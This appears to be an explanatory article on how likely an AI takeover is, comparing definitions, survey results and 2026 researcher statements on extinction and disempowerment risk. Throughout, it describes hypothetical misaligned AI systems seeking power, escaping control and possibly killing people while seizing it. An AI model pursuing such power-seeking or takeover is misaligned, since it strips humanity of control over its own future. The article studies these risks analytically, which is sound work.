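# How likely is an AI takeover, and how should decisions treat a small chance of catastrophe?

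## What an estimate of AI takeover measures

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not people survive it. People who worry about a takeover reason in roughly three steps. First, AI systems that plan towards goals would find money, computers and political influence useful for almost any goal. Second, developers do not yet know how to make sure that those goals leave room for human interests. Third, if such systems came to outperform people at most things and to outnumber them, they might win a contest for control. Many others, including some eminent AI researchers, think that at least one of these steps is fantasy.

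Both camps have given probability estimates, which range from less than 0.01 percent to more than 95 percent. Much of that range reflects real disagreement about the world, but some of it arises because people are estimating the chance of different events, using different dates, or making different assumptions about what happens first. Two people with the same beliefs about AI could therefore give estimates of 5 percent and 20 percent.

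### Which event

Disempowerment here means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. The everyday word is broader, and the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three meanings in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people and can make them do what they otherwise wouldn't. Incapacitation means that people lose the means of building a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement means that humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation, which could happen even if they still live comfortably. Most writing on takeover is about disenfranchisement, which is also the meaning that matches the definition above.

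Extinction means that no humans remain. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects, from any cause, including an asteroid. The forecasting surveys behind many of the figures define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, after which the survivors could rebuild. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, also use a threshold of about 10 percent, but they count people affected rather than people killed, so their definition includes mass unemployment and surveillance states.

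These events overlap without coinciding, as a few cases show.

| Case | AI takeover? | Existential catastrophe? | Global catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems seize power and quickly kill everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems seize power and leave nearly everyone alive | Yes | Usually yes, but disputed | No |
| Terrorists use AI to make a pandemic that kills 15 percent of humanity in a year | No | No, if civilisation recovers | Yes |
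| A dictator rules the world through AI systems that obey him | No | Yes, if nobody can ever remove the regime | Only if he kills on that scale |
| AI progress speeds up enormously and people stay in charge | No | No | No |

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an AI safety research organisation, assumes that misaligned AIs (systems that go badly against their developers' intentions) have seized effectively all power. On that assumption, the notes put the chance of human extinction at about 25 percent and the expected share of living people who die at about 50 percent. The main reason for expecting survivors is that keeping people alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources that such systems could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for human survival might be enough. But killing large numbers of people might help the AIs to seize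 power in the first place. The notes describe themselves as low-effort, and one reader who accepted their structure gave only a 10 to 15 percent chance that the AIs would care even a little. Anyone who accepts the 25 percent figure and thinks a takeover is 20 percent likely should put the chance of extinction through takeover at 5 percent.

Whether a takeover counts as an existential catastrophe may depend on how well people live under it. In the six-premise argument of Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the fifth premise is that AI systems permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and only the sixth is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Separating the two is sensible because, as *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes in discussing Bales, many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe.

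The pandemic is an example of what Grey and Segerie classify as misuse, in which people set out to do harm and the AI system may work as its designers intended. A person's probability for "catastrophe from AI" can reasonably include such a pandemic, but a probability for takeover cannot. If an AI system released the pathogen itself to try to gain control, that would be an attempted takeover. A failed attempt could still kill enough people to be a global catastrophe.

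With the dictator, what matters is who is in charge. Disenfranchisement in Bales's sense rules out even the whims of a single human ruler, so a world under one man's thumb does not qualify, and Redwood Research likewise leaves out AIs that some human group controls. Grey and Segerie do count a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential catastrophe. So the dictator may ruin humanity's prospects as thoroughly as a takeover would, and he still adds nothing to the probability of takeover. (In practice the line could blur. A ruler who depends on AI systems that he can't understand or check may not be ruling for long.)

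### The singularity is a different event

People often confuse AI takeover with the singularity, or intelligence explosion, in which AI drives AI progress so fast that years of advances happen in months. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes the mechanism as a loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then serve as a larger and faster research workforce and repeat the process.

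Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles depends on the returns to research effort, which economists write as r. New ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If r is below 1, this difficulty outweighs the growth in the workforce and progress fades. If r is exactly 1, the pace holds steady, and if it is above 1, the growing workforce more than makes up for the difficulty and progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 from past AI progress, though on limited data, and add that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold back progress.

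An intelligence explosion might not lead to an AI takeover. Chan and colleagues list loss of control as one uncertain consequence, along with the erosion of checks on power between states, companies and branches of government. An explosion could also go well and bring medical cures forward by decades. A takeover could also happen without an explosion. Carlsmith says that he puts less weight than some earlier writers on recursive self-improvement (AI systems repeatedly improving their successors). Companies and armies could gradually hand over one function after another to systems that eventually stop taking orders.

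An explosion plausibly makes takeover more likely, because people would have less time to notice and fix problems. But the two probabilities remain separate, and the rule that connects them is

P(takeover) = P(explosion) × P(takeover if explosion) + P(no explosion) × P(takeover if no explosion).

Suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to an intelligence explosion, a 20 percent chance to AI takeover if there is one, and a 4 percent chance to takeover if there isn't. Their overall probability of takeover is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.04, or 12 percent. Quoting their 50 percent as the chance of takeover would overstate it by a factor of about four.

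### What kind of number it is

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. The estimates are credences, which are probabilities that express how strongly a person believes something. Someone with a 10 percent credence in takeover is about as confident of it as they would be of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Some credences are more careful than others, and they can be quite unstable. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI safety researcher whose figures many people quote, has said that he might answer 33, 50 or 66 percent to the same question on different days, and that readers should treat his numbers as having half a significant figure.

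Answers from many people can be summarized by their median or their mean. The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. If five people say 1, 2, 5, 10 and 82 percent, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 20 percent. Surveys of AI risk often have this lopsided shape, with most answers low and a minority very high, so a headline that gives "the average" without specifying which one may be very misleading.

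A conditional probability is the chance of an event given that something else is true, while an unconditional probability covers every case. Redwood Research's 25 percent for extinction is the chance of extinction if AI takes over, not the overall chance that humanity dies out. Each of Carlsmith's premises has a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true, and multiplying these probabilities gives the unconditional probability of his whole scenario.

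An estimate of AI takeover depends on how hard humanity tries to prevent one, and people leave this condition unstated more often than any other. Christiano puts the chance that AI systems built by humans will take over at 15 percent, assuming realistic efforts to stop them. If nobody made any effort, he would say something like 50 percent. He doubts that "no effort" is fully coherent, since a company that wants a working product has to solve part of the problem anyway. Even so, two people who say 15 percent and 50 percent may only be assuming different levels of effort.

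### By when

An estimate also needs a time horizon. Let h be the chance that a takeover happens in a given year if none has happened before, and suppose that h is the same every year. The chance of getting through one year without a takeover is 1 − h. The chance of getting through n years is (1 − h)^n. So the chance of a takeover at some point during those n years is

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

and, turned round to find the yearly risk,

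h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

A 2026 estimate of a 10 percent risk by 2100 covers 74 years. If the yearly risk h is constant, then h = 1 − 0.9^(1/74), which is about 0.14 percent, or one chance in 700. A 10 percent risk within ten years gives h = 1 − 0.9^(1/10), about 1 percent, which is more than seven times as high. If that higher rate held until 2100, the total risk would be 54 percent.

The constant rate makes figures easier to compare, but it probably describes the risk badly. Today's systems may have no real chance of taking over, and the danger may come in a short period after much more capable ones arrive. Christiano, for example, puts almost all of his takeover probability within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Someone who expects no risk before 2040, about 1 percent a year for the next ten years, and none after that would also report "10 percent by 2100",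 although the average of 0.14 percent a year would be wrong for every year of that forecast.

### How the definition moves the number

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, ran an adversarial collaboration on AI risk, an exercise in which two groups who disagree try to work out why. It needed a question that a judge could settle from observable facts, so it defined existential catastrophe as extinction or "unrecoverable collapse". Collapse meant a period of at least a million years, starting before 2100, in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the human population stayed below one million.

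A commenter replied that this definition covers only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expects from AI takeover. He saw no reason why the economy would collapse. AI systems in control of the world would probably expand it massively, and he expected them to keep some humans around. In one of his scenarios the AIs kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people while taking power, then leave the survivors a minute share of an enormous economy. Output stays high, the population never drops below a million, and the institute's question resolves as "no catastrophe". In another scenario AI systems win legal rights, compete peacefully, and end up owning nearly everything. (Redwood Research's definition of takeover would leave that one out, as long as the AIs got their power through honest deals with humans.)

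If he is right about the quarter, someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe through takeover at 20 percent would answer the institute's question with 5 percent, counting only takeover. A reader who saw only the 5 percent would count that person among those who think the risk is below 10 percent.

The quarter is one commenter's guess, and the institute had some reason to use a narrower definition. Its researchers wanted a broader one but could not find a workable test for an "unrecoverable dystopia", and advisers from the worried camp thought extinction and collapse would cover enough. The worried participants also seem to have expected more deaths than the commenter did, since they gave a median probability of 32 percent that more than 60 percent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100.

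Other estimates show the same gap. In *AI Reference Classes*, Zachary Freitas Groff (2023) estimated the effects of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level abilities) from things people have compared it to, such as corporations and the rise of human intelligence. Depending on how he combined the comparisons, his mean estimates ran from about 0.03 to 4 percent for human extinction by 2070, and from about 16 to 26 percent for AGI control over the resources humans now hold. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* reports forecasts in which the median expert gave a 12 percent chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within five years, but a 3 percent chance of extinction.

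### P(doom)

People informally call all these figures P(doom), using the mathematical notation for the probability of an event. The phrase probably goes back to a 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on the discussion site LessWrong. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated the chance of the end of the world, and his examples, the Doomsday Clock and a 50 percent estimate by the astronomer Martin Rees, were not specifically about AI. AI researchers adopted the phrase as shorthand, and it reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to warn about AI.

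"P(doom)" has never had a fixed meaning. The essay *Disambiguating Doom* lists several events that could qualify, including the death of billions, human extinction, and the loss of a large part of the future's moral value. The term also doesn't specify a date or conditions, so two people who both say "my P(doom) is 10 percent" may be making different claims.

After Christiano gave a podcast interview in 2023, TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* put a 50 percent chance in its headline, while Noor Al-Sibai covered the same interview in *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*. Christiano had given 10 to 20 percent for an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and about even odds of "doom" in a looser sense shortly after AI reaches human level. To clear up the confusion, he wrote out his guesses separately. He gave 22 percent to an AI takeover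 and 11 percent to most humans dying because of one. He gave 20 percent to most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI for any reason, including war and terrorism, and 46 percent to humanity having irreversibly messed up its future in that time. The 46 percent includes outcomes in which no AI system ever takes control, such as permanent dystopias and unwise commitments.

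## What surveys of researchers and forecasters have found

Surveys avoid some of the confusion around Christiano's figures because all respondents to a survey answer the same questions, or one of a few set versions. But each survey team has picked different questions, and none of the teams below asked for the probability of AI takeover on its own, so their results need some interpretation.

### Researchers on extinction and disempowerment

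The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, which has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' announcement of the latest round, reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the newest survey. Respondents to the newest survey answered in December 2024, but the results were not published until September 2026. The response rate has dropped each time, from about 21 percent in 2016 to 17, 15 and then 10 percent.

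In 2016 AI Impacts asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents assumed that HLMI would exist one day and divided their probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median answers were 20 percent for an extremely good effect, 25 percent for one that is good on balance, 20 percent for a neutral one, 10 percent for one that is bad on balance, and 5 percent for an extremely bad one. (These add up to 80 percent, because medians of separate answers don't have to sum to 100.)

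The median respondent in 2022 also put the chance of an extremely bad effect at 5 percent. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions that Zhang and colleagues got 2 percent with a similar question.

Journalists usually quote a question that AI Impacts asked in October 2023, about the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

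Other respondents saw one of two variants. The first added a 100-year limit. The second asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, which is the closest AI Impacts has come to asking about takeover. The median answer to the second variant was 10 percent, which is oddly higher than the median for the broader question about AI advances. Losing control of AI is only one way those advances could lead to disaster, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. However, different people answered the two questions, and small changes in wording can change such answers.

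AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions, one about extremely bad outcomes and one about extinction or disempowerment. The median answer was at least 5 percent for all four wordings, and AI Impacts reports that between a third and a half of participants gave at least 10 percent. So the typical estimate of several percent doesn't depend on the wording of a single question.

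In the newest round, the median answer to the general question was 10 percent and the mean was 18.3 percent. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives a detailed account of the survey. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at any of six venues in 2023, and 2,052 responded. Removing those it had invited by mistake left 1,580 respondents. Across the 1,489 answers to all three versions of the question, the mean was 18.2 percent. Of these respondents, about 51 percent put the risk at 10 percent or more, and 26 percent put it at 25 percent or more.

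The doubling of the median in 14 months probably doesn't reflect a large change in opinion. The mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer with round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so the median can stay at 5 until half of the respondents say 10 or more. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10 percent was already between 38 and 51 percent, depending on the question. A fairly small shift in opinion could therefore have moved the median on the general question from 5 to 10 percent. So could a change in who took part, since the later survey had a different set of respondents and a lower response rate.

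Companies at the frontier of AI publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names, so the sample probably also underrepresents their researchers, whose views may matter most. The answers were already 21 months old when they were published.

Only one of the headline questions, the variant with the 100-year limit, has a deadline. Respondents' dates for HLMI give some idea of when they might expect trouble. The year by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059, then 2047, and then 2042 in the latest. But when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to do the work of every occupation, the latest answer was 2098. AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap between two milestones that sound almost the same, and the gap is a reason not to read too much into either date.

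In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Of those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59 percent gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely good one. In the latest round, 72 percent wanted more research on AI safety, but respondents split almost evenly on how fast AI should develop over the next five years: 34 percent preferred faster progress, 34 percent slower, and 29 percent the current speed.

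### Forecasters on mass death

The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly asked about deaths, which are easier to count than losses of control. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 169 participants included superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record on short-range questions, and experts on particular risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They made forecasts, exchanged arguments in teams, and could then revise their forecasts.

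The median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing a global catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, by 2100 at about 2 percent, and the chance of it causing extinction at about 0.4 percent. The domain experts' medians were about 12 and 3 percent. Months of argument did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

Individual answers varied widely around these medians. Seven people gave extinction from AI a probability of exactly zero. For the remaining superforecasters and experts combined, the 5th percentile was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37 percent.

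In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute put a similar question to its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, this time asking for forecasts conditional on the state of AI by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Between 19 May and 10 June, panel members estimated the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe in each scenario, with the same threshold of 10 percent of humanity.

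Assuming slow progress, the median expert gave a 0.08 percent chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. Assuming rapid progress, the figures were 1, 5 and 10 percent. Even in the rapid scenario, the experts placed nine-tenths of the century's risk after 2030.

The panel's medians of 2 percent and 10 percent each assume a particular scenario for AI progress, so neither is its overall probability. Someone who agrees with both medians for 2100 and sees a 25 percent chance of rapid progress would put the overall probability at 0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.02, or 4 percent, leaving out anything between the two scenarios. Someone who considers rapid progress 75 percent likely would get 8 percent. A good part of the disagreement about catastrophe by 2100 could therefore be disagreement about what AI will be able to do by 2030.

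Both the optimists and the pessimists on the panel thought the speed of AI development matters, because faster development leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed more about whether a disaster would become large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten governments into acting.

The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the chance at 15 percent by 2100, so the 10 percent for AI made up about two-thirds of the total risk. With slow progress, AI's share was about 30 percent. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. But if AI counts as the cause whenever it plays a part in a pandemic or a war, the 10 percent includes considerable risk unrelated to takeover.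 It also excludes any takeover that most people survive.

### Why some surveys produce much higher figures

People who work on existential risk give higher estimates than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, attendees of that year's Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, filled in a survey before the event. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100.

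That median is two and a half times what the AI researchers gave in December 2024, and it covers a shorter period. The event also differs somewhat. The published question does not single out AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that ended humanity would count. Selection probably explains much of the gap, since someone who thinks an existential catastrophe is likely has more reason to take up such work and attend such a meeting. But these people have probably also spent more time on the question than most of the authors on AI Impacts' mailing list, so it would be a mistake to dismiss their answers just because they chose the job.

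Self-selection can be even stronger in an audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people at a Harvard event on the subject, taken before it began. Their mean answer to a question adapted from AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 50.5 percent. The organisers had added a remark about AI development continuing unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. They also had people choose from ranges, whereas AI Impacts had asked for a number.

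Estimates are also higher when a survey counts less severe outcomes as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and revise their ratings after seeing their peers' reasoning. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran three rounds with 272 AI experts in late 2025. The experts judged that, if AI development continues on its present course, 18 of the 24 risks they considered each have a more than 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic results between 2025 and 2030.

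The Delphi study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy also qualified. A single very destructive hurricane can cause $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold is equivalent to more than 800 million deaths, about 800 times the Delphi figure. Almost anything that met the Delphi definition would be terrible but would leave humanity in charge of its own future.

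NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* gives the highest individual figures: 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities, 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks, 18 percent for the concentration of power, 16.6 percent for an AI race, and 12.8 percent for false information. "Dangerous capabilities" is the closest category to takeover because it covers systems that can act autonomously, improve themselves and persuade people, but it also includes harm from people who misuse such systems.

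Adding the 24 figures together, or multiplying the chances of avoiding each catastrophe, would not show that one is nearly certain by 2030, because a single event could fall into several categories. For example, a rogue system with dangerous capabilities could carry out a cyberattack. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) notes that the researchers warned against combining the figures. The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and companies take reasonable and cost-effective precautions. There, only five risks stayed above 10 percent, although all 24 stayed above 5 percent.

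The low bar is only part of the explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62 percent chance of this by the end of 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one in four chance that it happens by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly 15 percent by 2031, though medians don't multiply exactly. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5 percent chance by 2030 of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone, with the same financial threshold and a far higher one for deaths. Unlike the other panel, they could count damage to democracy and privacy, but they also seem to have been more worried.

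### What researchers worry about most

A survey from University College London appears to contradict the findings above. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to describe their worries in their own words, and only 3 percent of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry.

O'Donovan and colleagues collected authors' names from 43,325 AI papers on a preprint site and emailed 99,516 of them in June and July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3 percent finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses. The sample is broader than the one AI Impacts used because it includes scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it.

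The open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse with 9.9, misinformation with 8.8 and the effect on jobs with 7.1. More people named hype (5.1 percent) than the end of the world (3 percent). Another 4 percent named alignment and control, meaning keeping AI systems in line with human values and under human direction. Some of them may have had takeover in mind, so 3 percent could be a slight undercount of those most worried about it, though they would still be a small minority.

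O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mostly from how people use it. Some of the answers support this conclusion. One respondent said they were not worried about a superintelligent AI going rogue, but feared what people would do with much stupider systems. 87 percent of respondents thought that the benefits of AI outweigh or balance the risks.

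Still, a 3 percent share can coexist with a median estimate of 10 percent. Suppose a hundred researchers all put a 10 percent chance on AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment. They are also certain that AI-generated misinformation will get worse, and most of them expect large job losses. If each were asked what worries them most, 97 might name something already happening and three might name extinction. AI Impacts would report a median of 10 percent for this group, while O'Donovan and colleagues would report 3 percent.

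The difference in time frame makes this more likely. Fraud and misinformation are problems now, whereas AI Impacts' general question sets no date, so a respondent who answered 10 percent could be thinking of the next century. An open question also spreads answers across dozens of topics. Even the most common worry, malicious use, got only about a tenth of the answers, but the other respondents did not necessarily think it was unlikely.

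In other surveys, the same people showed both patterns. About half of the respondents in AI Impacts' latest round put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 percent or more. But when asked about the next thirty years, 83 percent thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 percent for powerful AI with badly set goals. The Delphi experts considered dangerous capabilities the most likely source of catastrophe by 2030, but only 21.6 percent ranked these capabilities among their top three concerns, according to IDM.

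This combination is hard to square with worrying in proportion to expected harm. Suppose half of someone's 10 percent is for extinction. A 5 percent chance of losing about 8 billion people comes to 400 million expected deaths, far more than deepfakes are likely to cause, so extinction would surely be the bigger worry. Perhaps people worry instead about what is close and what they could do something about. Or perhaps many of the 10 percent answers are loose guesses, given because a form required a number, and people would not act on them.

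O'Donovan and colleagues lean towards the second view. They object that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for probabilities hides how diverse and uncertain researchers' opinions are. They may be right, but they didn't ask anyone for a probability, so the 3 percent figure doesn't show whether the other 97 percent think the risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

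For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with safety concepts and their reactions to common arguments. Their answers split them into two clusters, those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may be unable to control. Of the experts, 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that resources and influence are useful for almost any goal, which is the first step in the argument for takeover.

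The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such concepts. Learning the arguments may make people worry more. It could equally be that people who already worry go and read about them, while those who find the subject silly don't bother. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later interviews suggest that many researchers now take the risk of automating AI research seriously. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 of 25 researchers named it as one of the most severe and urgent risks. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, half of respondents gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 40 percent chance or less of being broadly correct. The two groups aren't comparable, and 25 people is a very small sample. The interviewees' most frequent concerns were also about who would hold power and about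 companies making rapid progress in secret, neither of which requires AI to take control.

The newest poll is also small. The technology site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33 percent found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. Yet 48.5 percent expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, and only 9.7 percent expected it to be extremely negative. As in the larger surveys, many people saw a serious danger and still expected things to go well. Since "plausible" could mean 2 percent to one person and 40 percent to another, these answers can't be converted into a probability.

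### The figures side by side

AI Impacts' general question is the closest to AI takeover because it includes permanent disempowerment even if people survive. Percentages below are medians unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Source and date of answers | Who answered | Event | Horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Long-run effect of HLMI is "extremely bad", for example extinction | None | 5% |
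| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Same as in 2016 | None | 5% |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, October 2023 | 1,321 of 2,778 AI researchers | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | 5%; mean 16.2% |
| Portfolio, on AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | Same as in 2023 | None | 10%; mean 18.3% |
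| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100 | About 2% |
| Same tournament | Domain experts | Same | By 2100 | About 12% |
| Same tournament | Superforecasters; domain experts | AI causes human extinction | By 2100 | About 0.4%; 3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, May–June 2026 | AI experts, assuming slow progress | AI-related death of over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 0.08%; 1%; 2% |
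| Same panel | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | Same | By 2030; 2050; 2100 | 1%; 5%; 10% |
| Same panel | AI experts, assuming rapid progress | Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, from any cause | By 2100 | 15% |
| Same panel | AI experts | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By end of 2050 | 62% |
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment, no cause specified | Before 2100 | 25%; mean 34% |
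| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Audience at a Harvard event, beforehand | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | None | Mean 50.5% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | 272 AI experts | One given risk causes over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2025–2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks; highest 21.5% |
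| O'Donovan and colleagues, June–July 2024 | 3,718 answers from AI researchers | Existential risk is the respondent's greatest worry (not a probability) | None | 3% of researchers |
| Playtech, on Cybernews' poll of October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity (not a probability) | Five years | 30% of researchers find it "very plausible" |

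## What prominent researchers, the public and AI models say

Individual researchers volunteered many of the best-known estimates from late 2026 during a public row about AI companies, whereas survey teams choose whom to ask. Some of these volunteered estimates are far higher than the survey medians, and they cover different events and deadlines and assume different conditions.

### The warnings of September 2026

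On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In a thread on X, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the end of the decade.

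Coxon gave no percentage, and "could" is consistent with a chance of one in a thousand or one in two. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he also told CNN there is no risk of extinction right now, because current models can't outsmart people on that scale.

The thread drew more than 170 million views, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). He said this was his personal view and that current models pose a low risk. Like Coxon, he worries about superintelligence that arises when AI improves itself.

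Hubinger's estimate of 10 percent within ten years is for extinction, a much narrower event than takeover. Redwood Research's notes give a 25 percent chance of extinction if AI takes over. If Hubinger accepted that figure and thought extinction could come only through takeover, his estimate would imply a 40 percent chance of takeover within ten years. He may well expect a takeover to be deadlier than that, which would make the implied chance lower. The median domain expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3 percent chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100.

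The next day a BBC presenter asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, whether he agreed that the chance was above 10 percent. He answered that nobody knows how to estimate it, but that 10 percent "seems not an unreasonable estimate", as NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026) reports. The presenter had suggested that number, and Hinton might also have found 5 or 20 percent reasonable if she had asked about those instead.

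Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of AI leading to human extinction at at least 10 percent and called this "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Other researchers voiced similar concerns without giving numbers. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected statements from nine people, including Coxon. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that Coxon's sentiment was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be quite lucky to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. A few days later, Bilal Chughtai, who had left Google DeepMind in July, warned that time might be running out (Abraham and Kalia, 2026, *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could kill all humans*).

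### Why these statements are not a sample

The replies show that some people with inside knowledge of the companies take the risk of extinction seriously, but not how many. Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 put the risk above 10 percent and 900 think it is negligible. The worried researchers have a good reason to support a colleague's warning, so perhaps one in ten does so publicly. The others have less reason to get involved, so perhaps one in 300 does. That makes ten worried posts and three unworried ones, so about three-quarters of the posts would express a view that only a tenth of the researchers hold.

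The statements are also not independent. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own, but he then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly amplified what he said. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes this network and the critics who saw the episode as a coordinated push for regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Even without coordination, people who read the same essays and socialise together tend to arrive at similar estimates.

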